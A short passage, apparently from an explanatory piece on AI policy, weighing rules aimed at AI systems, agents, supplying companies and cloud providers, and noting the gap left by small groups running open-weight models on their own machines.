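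They also propose rules for systems built on models, for AI agents, for the companies that supply them and for the cloud services that run them. A rule for companies would avoid much of the argument over what counts as training, because it could cover everything a large developer does. But it would miss a small group that downloaded an open-weight model and built better tools around it. Cloud companies might notice such a group if it rented a lot of computing power, but not if it ran a small model on its own machines.
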